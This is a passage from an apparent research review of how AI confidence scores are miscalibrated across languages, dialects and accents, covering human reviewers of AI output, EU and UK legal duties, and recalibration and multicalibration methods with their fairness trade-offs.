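Yao and colleagues then had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, translate every request into English before the services saw it. This nearly removed the gap at 0.9, but English kept a clear lead when each language had its own threshold:

| English lead, in points | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests right in both languages, threshold 0.9 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
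| The same, after translation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Coverage at a 5% error target | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, after translation | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

With translation, gpt-6-luna's Swahili coverage (the share of answers accepted without review) rose from 36% to 58%, almost level with English. But the error rate among accepted Swahili answers also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%, so some of the extra accepted answers were wrong. Comparing coverage at a fixed threshold therefore makes translation look better than it is. At a common error target, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

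At 0.9, the gap shrank about as much without the translations that matched the original wording, which were about 18% of the total. Those matches were a concern because the requests were originally in English, so translating them back might just recover the originals, which the services may have seen in training.

Better evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who compared 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages with human translations into English. Among requests that a service got right in both versions, the English translation passed the confidence threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the original. Awkward translation into the African languages can't explain this gap, because the requests were originally written in those languages.

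Translation software could still fail where people need it most. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Jev identified sentiment and emotion in sentences written in Indonesia's regional languages. Translating the sentences into Indonesian with a small open model lowered Jev's accuracy in 6 of 13 comparisons. Translation helped in Buginese, which Jev understood poorly, but mostly added mistakes where Jev already understood the original.

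### From languages to dialects and accents

All of these measurements concern languages rather than dialects. Fadli and colleagues' work may be the closest to dialect, because some of the regional languages share much of their vocabulary with Indonesian and the same sentences exist in both. Jev's calibration, measured by ECE, was no worse in the regional languages, but its selective error, averaged over all coverage levels, was 4 to 9 points higher than in Indonesian. Some of that increase comes from lower accuracy. A company that tuned its threshold on Indonesian would let through more errors from regional speakers than it expected.

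Researchers could run Yao and colleagues' comparison on a real dialect without making new recordings. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) introduces recordings of a native speaker of both Standard German and Bavarian making the same requests in each. Researchers could take the requests that a model gets right in both varieties and count how often each version passes the threshold. Because the voice, content and recording conditions are the same, a gap would be hard to attribute to anything but the dialect, though one speaker can't represent all Bavarians.

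For accents, Cambridge could compare how often Linguaskill sends tests from speakers of different first languages to examiners. Xu and colleagues don't report these rates, but they say the software is reliable only for speech that resembles its training data. If its confidence falls enough for unfamiliar accents, those speakers will get an examiner more often, which may be an advantage because results can take up to 48 hours anyway. If its confidence doesn't fall enough, the software will give them more wrong grades.

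## Can human reviewers catch the errors a model is sure of?

A confidence threshold lets confident errors through without review. In many jobs, though, a person is supposed to read everything, as when a doctor signs a consultation note or an editor goes through a whole transcript. These reviewers could catch a confident error if something made them doubt it, or if they could make out the speaker's words better than the software did.

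### Underlining doubtful words

Underlining low-confidence words could help reviewers find errors. Kuhn and colleagues tested how well this could work with their nine recognisers. For each transcript, they picked the confidence threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms, which required a reference transcript. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the wrong words.

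For Whisper, those figures were 48% and 54%. At those rates, a 1,000-word transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 90 words underlined, 47 of them transcribed correctly, and 37 errors left unmarked. An editor would probably do worse, because the best threshold varied a lot between transcripts and nobody knows it in advance.

The researchers then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while the audio played, without replaying it. Participants cut the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences were not significant. When few words were underlined, participants changed underlined errors more often than other errors, but the underlined errors may have been easier to spot anyway. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating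 and seven had started to ignore it.

That people fixed almost half of the errors in one pass, with no help, is a good argument for human review. But they were checking their own language, and the study didn't compare dialects. Where overconfidence leaves a dialect speaker's errors unmarked, an editor may take the clean line as a sign of accuracy and read it less carefully. (Kuhn and colleagues warned their participants that unmarked words could be wrong.)

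### Learning to distrust the score

Researchers have also tested how people respond to deliberately wrong confidence scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which city a photo showed. Participants chose one of three answers, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group of 42, but its average confidence differed between groups.

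| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | People who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When an AI overstated its confidence by 10 points, people followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% when its confidence was calibrated. Most people thought the overconfident AI's scores were about right, and they trusted it as much as others trusted the calibrated one.

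In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with an overconfident AI now recognised the problem, and they accepted its wrong advice less often. But they also trusted its answers less overall and rejected more of the right ones, so their results didn't improve significantly. Simply warning reviewers that a system is overconfident about a dialect could have the same effect.

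More practice may help. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, with its confidence as their only useful clue, and told them immediately whether each judgement was correct. Over 50 trials, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten to 87% in the last ten, about the same as people with a calibrated AI. The share of the overconfident AI's wrong answers that people accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

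Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula. If c is the stated confidence and v is the chance that a person believes the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value. After each trial, people adjust b and w according to how wrong they were.

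This is encouraging for a model that is overconfident with everyone, but less so when overconfidence depends on the speaker. In the earlier example, every word had a confidence of 0.9, and accuracy was 90% overall but only 72% on group B's 100 words. A reviewer who learns a single rule from all 1,000 words will learn to take the score at face value, but for group B, b should be about −1.25. The reviewer could learn a separate rule for that group, but would have only 100 words to learn it from, compared with 900 for the other speakers.

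The experiment was also unusually easy to learn from. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. In real recognisers, the confidence scores of right and wrong words overlap heavily, and a reviewer who mishears a word the same way as the recogniser usually gets no feedback.

People may not pay much attention to a model's confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, and its effect varied substantially with the quality of the AI's explanation.

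### Confident words in four languages

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and people may read those words differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had three models answer exam questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", and the person chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

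The table combines the two parts for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models. All three are from 2024 and now old.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

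The last row is the product of the other two. It's a rough estimate, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed doubt, but the extra hedging protected users less than its frequency suggests. Hedging is also more common in ordinary Japanese, and the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

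People treated hedges in French and German much as they did in English. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong most often in Mandarin, at 18%, but the researchers didn't measure reliance in that language, partly because the models rarely hedged in it.

Rathi and colleagues note that expressions of uncertainty vary between dialects as well as languages, but they didn't test any dialects. A company that adds "I'm not certain" to doubtful answers should check that each group of users understands it as a reason to look the answer up.

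### What court reporters understood

A reviewer who understands the speaker can notice that the text is wrong even without a useful warning. The court-reporter study by Jones and colleagues suggests that professionals often don't understand AAE well enough to do this. The 27 reporters were about a third of Philadelphia's official pool. They heard each of the 83 sentences twice, with ten seconds to finish writing, and said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

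Court reporters transcribing African American English got 82.9% of words right, but only 59.5% of their sentences were fully correct. In 31% of cases, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. "He don't eat meat" became "He's bindling me". "That cop partner been got transferred" means that the transfer happened a good while ago, but one court reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

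Jones and colleagues also asked the reporters to put each sentence into standard English, which they did correctly about a third of the time at best. Jones's summary is inconsistent, giving 33% right in one place and 77% wrong in another. Some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence. A reviewer who misunderstands a sentence can't use its meaning to notice a wrong word.

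The sentences were chosen for their AAE grammar and came without any context, so reporters might do better with real testimony. They were also writing from scratch, whereas a reviewer would have a draft that could help or mislead them.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

How much a reviewer helps depends on whether they mishear the same words as the recogniser. Suppose a recogniser gets 200 of a dialect speaker's 1,000 words wrong. A reviewer mishears 170 of the 1,000, about the same rate as the court reporters, and leaves the draft unchanged wherever they mishear. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the recogniser's, the reviewer mishears 17% of the 200 words the recogniser got wrong, so 34 errors remain. If the reviewer mishears 60% of those 200 words, 120 errors remain, even though the reviewer still mishears 170 words in total.

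Human reviewers and speech recognisers may well make the same errors, because both have probably had much more practice with standard English and both use expected wording to decide what was said. A reporter who doesn't know the stressed "been" of AAE hears the name "Ben". When a recogniser outputs "he'll be" for "he be" with high confidence, the standard phrase also looks natural to a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect. Reading a fluent transcript may also lead the reviewer to hear its words in the audio.

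Some indirect evidence supports this. Amazon's human transcribers disagreed more often about speech from the group whose speech its voice assistant recognised badly. And in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), an experiment on decisions made with AI help, people found it extremely hard to reach the right answer when their own confidence and the AI's were both misplaced. But people and recognisers needn't make the same mistakes. A recogniser is unlikely to write "He's bindling me", and a draft with the right words would have helped that reporter.

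A direct test would need recordings in a dialect and in a standard variety, with reference transcripts checked by people who speak each one. Reviewers would transcribe some recordings from scratch and correct the recogniser's draft of others. For the recordings transcribed from scratch, researchers could then calculate

overlap = share of words both get wrong / (share the recogniser gets wrong × share the reviewer gets wrong)

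A value of 1 means the errors are unrelated. In the example where 120 errors remain, the value is about 3.5. If reviewers miss even more errors when they see the draft, the draft is misleading them. Splitting the results by confidence would show whether reviewers are especially likely to miss the recogniser's most confident errors. No published study seems to have done this for a dialect.

### Reviewers who know the dialect

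It is unclear from the Philadelphia study whether the natural remedy, employing reviewers who speak the dialect, would work. Black court reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, but they made up only about 26% of the sample, or roughly seven people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. There was weak evidence that they understood the accents better but still struggled with the grammar.

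Not all Black people speak AAE. Several of the Black reporters said they didn't talk like the people in the recordings, while one white reporter understood the stressed "been" every time. Employers should therefore test whether reviewers understand the dialect rather than guess from their ethnicity.

Training might also help. Jones has worked on a course for transcribers, but the study didn't test one. Reporters, unlike someone who edits a recording the next day, can also ask a witness to clarify, but Jones writes that courts strongly discourage this in practice, despite officially encouraging it.

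### Hiding a doubtful prediction or flagging it

When a model is unsure, the software can hide its prediction and let a person decide alone, or show the prediction with a caution. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare these designs under UK law, using hypothetical systems that predict whether people will repay a loan or reoffend. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

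H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of one of the two outcomes. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.47 when p is 0.9. Above a chosen value of H, the software either hides the prediction or adds a yellow flag.

Neither rule mentions race or sex, but either could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Models are often less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data. If the software hides uncertain predictions, more people from those groups will wait longer and depend on the judgement of whichever official gets their case.

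Sargeant and colleagues argue that hiding predictions would be hard to justify because there are less harmful alternatives, including recalibration and the yellow flag. The flag keeps everyone in the same process and gives the official more information. They consider the flag legally safer, though not always lawful.

They worry most that officials might use the flag as a reason to overrule favourable predictions. For example, if a model predicts with some doubt that an applicant will repay, a prejudiced lender might use that doubt to refuse the loan. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most human overrides of algorithmic recommendations were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. A minority of decision-makers did improve on the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

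The choice between these designs makes no difference for confident errors. If a model gives a prediction a confidence of 0.95 when the real chance for that group is 0.75, the prediction's entropy is low, so the official sees it with no flag. Sargeant and colleagues accept that models may be miscalibrated within groups. Public bodies have a duty to consider equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues therefore argue that a public body is unlikely to meet the duty if it buys a system without asking about its calibration within groups.

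Dialect itself isn't a protected characteristic, so a speaker would probably have to show a disadvantage linked to race.

Since a reform in 2025, some safeguards in UK data protection law apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation could add a reviewer who approves nearly everything and argue that those safeguards no longer apply. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recording the model's uncertainty, whether the reviewer agreed, and why.

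### Doctors' notes in the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already relies on this kind of review. AI scribes listen to consultations and draft notes for doctors to check. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began researching scribes after patients reported that they were putting errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that the watchdog found errors of both kinds. The NHS uses 27 AI scribe products, none of which the UK regulates as a medical device. According to the Guardian, patients had spotted errors that their doctors missed.

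Patients could also review the notes, since they know what they said, whatever their dialect. They can't check everything, though, because they may not know the right name of a drug, and they can only correct notes that they see.

The Healthwatch findings don't show whether the scribes made more errors for some accents, or how confident they were. In a survey by Blease and colleagues (2026), *Ambient AI in primary care*, British family doctors were especially concerned about accuracy in complex and multilingual consultations. But in simulated consultations, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* found that a patient's accent didn't significantly change the total number of errors, though one kind of speech impairment made recognition much less accurate. Most errors in the summaries were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice because there is no wrong word to see.

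### What EU law will ask of overseers

The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice when it performs unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system.

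These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The list includes many uses in hiring, policing and the courts. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

A general reminder about overreliance wouldn't be enough for an interview tool that is overconfident with some accents. Participants in Li, Yang and colleagues' study knew their AI was overconfident and still couldn't use it well. To understand the tool's limitations, an overseer would need its calibration figures for each accent. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also provide competent oversight, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A regulator could reasonably take "competent" to include understanding the people whose speech the overseer is checking,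 but Article 14 doesn't mention dialect.

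## How can calibration be corrected for each group, and what does correction leave unrepaired?

People find it hard to adjust for a system's overconfidence even when they know about it, so it makes sense to correct the confidence scores before anyone sees them. Recalibration does this without retraining the system. Developers collect outputs that people have marked right or wrong, fit a curve that turns raw confidence into a better estimate of accuracy, and apply the curve to the scores of new outputs.

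A single calibration curve for all speakers would not help with groups A and B, the invented speakers whose words all got a confidence of 0.9. Across both groups, 90% of the words are right, so the curve would keep the confidence at 0.9, and B's words would still be right only 72% of the time.

### A separate curve for each group

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a number T before softmax turns them into probabilities:

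p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for option k. For the recogniser that scored a wrong word at 6 and the right one at 2, a T of 4 would lower the wrong word's probability from 0.98 to 0.73. Developers choose the T that makes the right answers in their labelled data as probable as possible.

Platt scaling uses two numbers, so it can shift scores as well as stretch or compress them. A common version is

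log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the raw confidence and q the corrected one. With b at 1, an a of −1.25 turns B's 0.9 into 0.72, and an a of 0.25 turns A's 0.9 into 0.92.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* fitted a separate temperature for each of two small open models in each language, using half of the questions, and tested it on the other half:

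| | Accuracy | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 8.7 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 10.9 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 3.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 5.7 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Qwen needed such high temperatures because its confidence was almost always close to 1. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 55% of the Arabic questions, but only 52% of those answers were right.

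If Qwen scores one option 20 points above each of the other three, the English temperature gives that option a confidence of 0.77 and the Arabic temperature gives it 0.68. A developer who fitted the correction on English alone could leave Arabic speakers with confidence scores several percentage points too high. But the study didn't test a shared temperature, and its Arabic and English questions came from different exams, so language may not explain the difference in temperature.

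### When a group has little data

A separate curve for each group needs labelled data from that group, and small groups have the least. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, calculate how much data developers need to correct each group bin by bin. With 1,000 labelled answers in total, developers need about 300 in every bin to guarantee, with high probability, that no bin is off by more than 10 points, so a dialect with 200 labelled answers wouldn't have enough for even one bin.

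One solution is partial pooling, which draws a small group's correction towards the one for everybody. Manggala and colleagues use this formula for the chance that an answer is right:

log(chance right / chance wrong) = B₀ + U_g + (B₁ + V_g) × h

Here h is the stated confidence, and all groups share B₀ and B₁. U_g and V_g are adjustments for group g. They stay close to zero unless the group's data clearly support larger ones.

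A simpler version shows how this works. Suppose the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, and the true gaps of different groups typically vary by 5 points around it (a variance of 25). The correction multiplies a group's observed gap by

weight = 25 / (25 + sampling variance)

If group B's observed gap is 18 points, the result depends on how many of its words people have checked:

| Words checked | Sampling variance | Weight | Correction | B's new confidence |
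|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80.6 | 0.24 | 4 points | 0.86 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 0.55 | 10 points | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 17 points | 0.73 |

(This treats the words as independent. Words from the same few speakers would count for less.)

Partial pooling makes corrections more accurate on average, because extreme gaps in small samples are usually partly luck. But if B's gap really is 18 points, a developer who has checked only 100 words will leave the confidence scores for B 8 points too high. Groups with unusual speech and little data lose the most from partial pooling.

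Manggala and colleagues tested their method on groups of similar questions, not groups of people. When a small model called Mistral stated its confidence on exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups was 0.64. Platt scaling with one curve for all questions reduced the gap to 0.26, and partial pooling followed by a correction for each group reduced it to 0.15. A fully pooled curve followed by a correction for each group reduced it to 0.16, so most of the improvement over Platt scaling came from correcting each group rather than from partial pooling.

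### Groups that overlap

A speaker can be old, female and Nigerian, and separate curves for age, gender and accent could give the same word three different scores. Multicalibration handles this with a series of small corrections:

1. Round every confidence score to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For each group and each level of confidence, compare confidence with accuracy. Each combination of a group and a level is a cell.
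3. Find the cell where the share of all outputs multiplied by the squared gap is largest.
4. Shift the scores in that cell to the cell's accuracy.
5. Repeat until every group's error is within a chosen tolerance.

Shifting one cell can change others. Suppose a speech recognizer gives a confidence of 0.9 to 100 words from dialect speakers, of which 72 are right, and to 100 words from older people, of which 80 are right. Older dialect speakers said 40 of these words, which count in both groups, and 26 of the 40 are right. Shifting the dialect speakers' words to 0.72 takes those 40 words out of the older people's cell at 0.9. The 60 words left in that cell are 90% right, so it no longer needs correcting. But the 40 words now have a confidence of 0.72 and are only 65% right, which the next round may correct.

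This process can't go on forever, because each shift lowers the Brier score. If every word in a cell has confidence v and a share u of them are right, the cell's average squared error is

(v − u)² + u(1 − u)

Shifting v to u removes the first term, so the Brier score for all words falls by the cell's share times the squared gap. Group B's cell holds 10% of the words, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.72, so shifting its confidence to 0.72 lowers the overall score by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324, from 0.0900 to about 0.0868. Because the score can't fall below zero, only a limited number of shifts can each lower it by a worthwhile amount. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit, with rounding included, of 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerance, which is 400 rounds for an α of 0.1.

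The guarantee is weakest for small groups. Detommaso and colleagues require a group's average squared gap to be below α divided by the group's share of the data. With an α of 0.001, a group with 90% of the words can be off by about 3 points, one with 10% by 10 points, and one with 1% by 32 points. If B had 1% of the words, its gap of 18 points would be within the limit. A developer can set a stricter tolerance, but then the corrections depend on cells with very few words.

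### Multicalibration for language models

Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration to language models. They tested four models, all now old, on six sets of questions. Since questions don't come with group labels, the researchers formed groups either by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics.

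The original algorithm overfitted the training sample. To reduce this, the revised algorithm corrects larger cells, such as all scores below 0.4 instead of only those at 0.4, and applies a version of Platt scaling within each cell instead of one fixed shift. It also stops when a cell is too small or when a correction no longer helps on held-out data.

The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for four of the 16 exam topics. (These are square roots of the average squared gaps, in points.)

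| Topic | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | One curve for all topics | Improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Ethics | 42 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
| Religion | 30 | 28 | 26 | 25 |

The improved algorithm did best on most topics, but a single curve that ignored topics was nearly as good and beat the original algorithm on 12 of the 16. One curve can fix most of the problem when a model is overconfident about everything to a similar degree, but not when the groups' errors cancel out. *Measuring multi-calibration* also found that isotonic regression, a simple method that fits the best curve that never goes down, was hard to beat. So developers should compare any elaborate method with a single curve first.

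*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Meta researchers, argues that companies have made little use of multicalibration because existing methods require people to specify the groups, can't handle enough data, or may harm other measures of performance. It proposes an algorithm meant to avoid these problems.

Groups don't have to describe the question or the person asking it. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, also group answers by what a model writes while reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or considers several answers. After calibration by topic, one set of answers about computer security had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%, which looks fine. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, it was right only 50% of the time, compared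 with 91% otherwise, and its confidence was about 76% in both cases. (There were fewer than 100 of these answers.)

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four sets of questions. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no access to the topic labels.

The same might work for dialects. If a model is uncertain between two readings of "he be working", its reasoning could show that uncertainty without anyone identifying the speaker's dialect. But if the model confidently misreads the sentence, its reasoning would show no uncertainty. Nobody seems to have published work on multicalibrating a speech recogniser or language model by dialect.

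### Can ordinary training do the job?

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to think that a separate correction may sometimes be unnecessary. If a simple shift for one group would lower a network's squared error, a slightly larger network could have learned that shift. A large network that has reached nearly the lowest error possible for its size should therefore have few such corrections left to make.

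This is less reassuring for a small dialect group. Correcting B's 18-point gap lowers the overall Brier score by only 0.00324, and by a tenth of that if B supplies 1% of the words, so training could come very close to the minimum and still leave the gap. The argument also applies to the kind of data and the loss that developers used in training, so it supports few conclusions about speakers missing from the data or about language models after instruction tuning. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning made token probabilities worse calibrated.

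### When nobody knows the speaker's group

Developers can pay volunteers to say which groups they belong to, but a customer who phones a bank usually hasn't told the system theirs, so it has to infer which correction to use.

Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, start with a network that predicts whether a recogniser's output is right. They then search labelled recordings for groups, defined by combinations such as gender and recording length, that have unusually many errors. Finally, they retrain the network to recognise which of these groups, if any, a new recording belongs to. The network needs demographic labels only during training.

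When the network had to recognise two difficult groups in audiobook recordings, it misclassified 16% of the recordings. Without the earlier training on errors, it misclassified 32%, so learning where a recogniser fails seems to help identify the groups it fails. With five groups, it misclassified 31%. The test recordings came from only 40 speakers, and those in a second test, on voice commands, came from only ten. In the second test, the two hardest groups were defined by the length and content of the command, not by who was speaking. The researchers didn't use the groups to correct confidence.

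A dialect classifier is a more direct approach. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) trained one at Google to detect African American English (AAE). On 100 recordings that people had checked, it found 94.7% of the AAE, and 89% of its AAE labels were correct. On a larger set, it found only 30.6% of the AAE, and 79.4% of its AAE labels were correct.

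Suppose a developer uses such a classifier to correct calibration for groups A and B, and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's. B's overconfidence falls from 18 points to about 3 with the better figures, but only to about 14 with the worse ones, because most of B's words then get A's correction. Yet the words the classifier assigned to A and those it assigned to B would each look perfectly calibrated. To find the remaining gap, the developer would have to test people whose dialect is known.

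### Objections to using group labels

Koudounas and colleagues avoid asking for demographic information during use because of privacy. Using a classifier instead doesn't fully resolve that concern, since it infers something close to ethnicity from a person's voice, possibly without their knowledge. Letting people choose their own variety of English in the settings would be more transparent, though many wouldn't do it.

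Another objection to separate calibration curves is that a fair system should treat everyone the same way. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, call this procedural fairness and contrast it with substantive fairness, which concerns outcomes. Separate curves violate procedural fairness because they give speakers from different groups different confidence for the same raw score.

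But without the correction, the same score means different things for different speakers. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out that if a court's risk scores were miscalibrated by race, judges would have an incentive to consider race when reading them. An editor who learns that a score of 0.9 means 0.72 for some speakers has a similar incentive, and may discount the scores of anyone who sounds like them.

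Choosing a curve by race could also count as direct discrimination, which UK law rarely allows an organisation to justify. Choosing it by dialect or by features of the recording may be legally safer, but these can stand in for race. The correction affects speakers even if it only describes how reliable the software is. If words scoring below 0.9 go to a person for review, lowering B's scores to 0.72 sends all of B's words to review, so B's members get fewer hidden errors but slower service.

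### What no curve can reorder

Correcting confidence doesn't help an editor find the errors within a group. If a correction keeps the outputs in the same order of confidence, AUROC doesn't change. This is why recalibration couldn't recover the 43 points of coverage that Grimbly's models lost through imperfect ranking in African languages.

Separate curves can change how words from different groups rank by confidence. Before correction, all of A's and B's words had a confidence of 0.9, so their pooled AUROC was 0.50. After correction, A's words have 0.92 and B's have 0.72, and the pooled AUROC rises to 0.60. An editor can now tell that B's words should be checked first, but AUROC within each group is still 0.50, so the scores don't help identify which 28 of B's 100 words are wrong. Reporting only the pooled figure would make the improvement look more useful than it is.

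The medical study shows that confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless for choosing which answers to trust. After temperature scaling, 98% of Jais's Arabic answers had a confidence of about 0.27 or 0.33, close to its accuracy of 31%. The study also ranked answers by the model's lead, meaning the gap between its chosen option and the runner-up. Temperature scaling divides every lead by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so Jais's AUROC in Arabic was 0.58 at every temperature. Qwen's leads were more informative, especially in English. Keeping only the 20% of answers with the largest leads cut its error rate from 44% to 10% in English, but only from 57% to 35% in Arabic.

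Improving the ranking of outputs within a group requires new information about each output. Fedorova and colleagues' method could improve the ranking because it used the model's reasoning as well as its score.

Recalibration also carries over mistakes in the data. If transcribers have changed "he working" to "he's working", the curve will assign too little confidence to words that the recogniser got right. And the curve can't account for words that the recogniser left out, because they have no confidence scores to adjust.

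### Why equal accuracy matters for equal treatment

Even when scores are calibrated for each group, correct words can get higher scores on average in one group than in another, and so can wrong words. The conflict between calibration and equal average scores became well known through COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants had received higher risk scores on average than white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were calibrated, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021). The paper credits Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova with proving that a system generally can't meet both standards.

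For speech recognition, let a be a group's accuracy, R the average confidence of its right words, and W the average confidence of its wrong words. If the scores are calibrated, average confidence equals accuracy:

aR + (1 − a)W = a

Rearranging this gives a form of the equation in Pleiss and colleagues' paper:

1 − R = W × (1 − a) / a

For group A, with an accuracy of 92%, the fraction (1 − a)/a is 0.087. For group B, at 72%, it is 0.389. R and W can therefore both be the same in the two groups only if W is 0 and R is 1, which would mean that the scores identify every error with certainty. Otherwise, something has to differ:

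| | Group A (92% right) | Group B (72% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of right words, if wrong words average 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Confidence of wrong words, if right words average 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

If the recogniser gives wrong words the same confidence in both groups, it has to give B's correct words much lower confidence, so more of them will probably be sent to a person. To give correct words the same confidence in both groups, it would have to be far better at detecting its errors for B, the group it recognises less accurately.

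Pleiss and colleagues show that developers can sometimes equalise one of these averages without losing calibration, but only by making the scores less informative for the better-served group. The developers would give a random share of that group's words the group's average confidence instead of their own. This wouldn't work for the right words in the table's top row, because giving all of A's words a confidence of 0.92 would still leave them well above B's 0.77. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that choosing one goal may be better than compromising.

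*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues for choosing calibration, on the grounds that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. That seems right for a score that an editor uses to decide what to check, because the editor needs 0.9 to mean the same thing for every speaker. But the extra delays for B's correct words still disadvantage B.

The conflict is also less permanent here than in criminal justice. In the COMPAS dispute, the groups differed in how often people reoffended. Here they differ in how often the recogniser is right, which its developers can improve. If B's accuracy rose to 92%, the equation would no longer imply a conflict.

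### Giving people several possible answers

When a single answer is unreliable, a model can offer a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers take labelled questions and record how far the model's probability for the right option falls below 1. They find a cut-off that about 90% of these shortfalls stay within, then answer new questions with every option whose shortfall is within that cut-off.

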